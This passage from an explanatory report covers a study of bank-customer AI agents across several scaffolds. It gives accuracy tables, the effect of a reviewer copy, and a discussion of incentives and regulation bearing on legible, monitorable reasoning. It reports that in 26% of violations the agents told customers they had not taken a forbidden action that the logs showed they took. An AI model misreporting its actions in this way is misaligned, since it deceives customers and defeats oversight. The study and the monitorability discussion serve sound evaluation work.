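Software scored the 3,120 runs from the record of what the agents did. A run counted as correct only if the agent did nothing forbidden and took every required action.

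| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen did best of the four models with the reviewer and worst when it had to search for the rules. Its two scores differed by 11.5 points, or 18 of 156 cases. The scaffold made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A bank that tested the models in one scaffold and then used another could therefore choose the wrong model.

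The exact rankings are uncertain because neighbouring models were close together. The difference in the scaffold's effect between models also fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Other research is divided. Huyut cites a study by Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in six models' safety scores.

The reviewer, a second copy of the model, cut the share of runs with violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests, but the agents needed about 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day rule, where the agents got 66.7% of cases right with or without it. It probably made the same mistakes with dates as the first copy.

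A fixed workflow helped less than Huyut expected. He had predicted that agents choosing their own steps would more often perform them out of order, such as by disclosing an account balance before checking the customer's identity. In the 144 cases that tested this for each scaffold, the pipeline, tool loop and memory versions produced no such violations, and the search version produced five. These models followed simple rules about order without the fixed workflows that many businesses impose to make their agents reliable.

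The study also shows why it matters which records people inspect. In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. Someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, but the scaffold's log showed that the agent had taken the action. The 26% figure comes from an exploratory analysis by two language models, with a human check. The main results may not apply to leading commercial models, since Huyut used medium-sized ones with their reasoning mode off.

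### What pulls research one way or the other

Benchmarks mostly reward average success, so a developer can raise an agent's score by getting it to solve more tasks some of the time, even if it remains inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues find that models have become noticeably better at following rules and stating their confidence accurately, and suggest that developers deliberately trained them to do so. They recommend that benchmarks repeat every task and vary the conditions, which would give developers a reason to work on consistency as well.

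Customers want reliable systems. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But demand for reliability depends on how people use an agent. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer usually checks the work. An agent that pays refunds without human approval needs to be much more consistent.

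Commercial pressures are less favourable to legible reasoning. Customers complain about the cost of advanced models, and hidden reasoning can be cheaper. Kahn points out that hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on what it writes. But developers need to understand what went wrong when an agent causes harm. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

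Regulators could require both properties, but they have been slow to address agents. According to Huyut, American banking regulators revised their model risk guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from it. After that summer's incidents, O'Keefe and Winter argued in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Korbak and colleagues had already recommended that developers test monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

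### Whether elicitation redirected research

The history of written reasoning is the best evidence that elicitation changed the direction of research. Users and researchers found that asking models to write out their steps improved results, developers trained models to reason that way, and safety researchers then began to study the text as a means of oversight.

That sequence does not show what would have happened otherwise. Several people discovered step-by-step prompting independently, so researchers would probably have found it soon anyway, and the design of the networks gave them a reason to use it. If so, elicitation revealed a useful property of the existing design but did not create a lasting preference for legible systems. OpenAI's use of looping in Astra fits this explanation, since OpenAI could get more reasoning without text and chose to do so, within limits.

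The evidence is weaker still for reliability. Businesses use scaffolds to make agents more dependable, but the studies described here compare finished systems and do not trace why researchers built them. Developers' records would be more informative, especially if they showed how much weight a company gave to legibility when it chose a cheaper design. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers should document any decision to adopt a design without monitorable reasoning in the model's system card.
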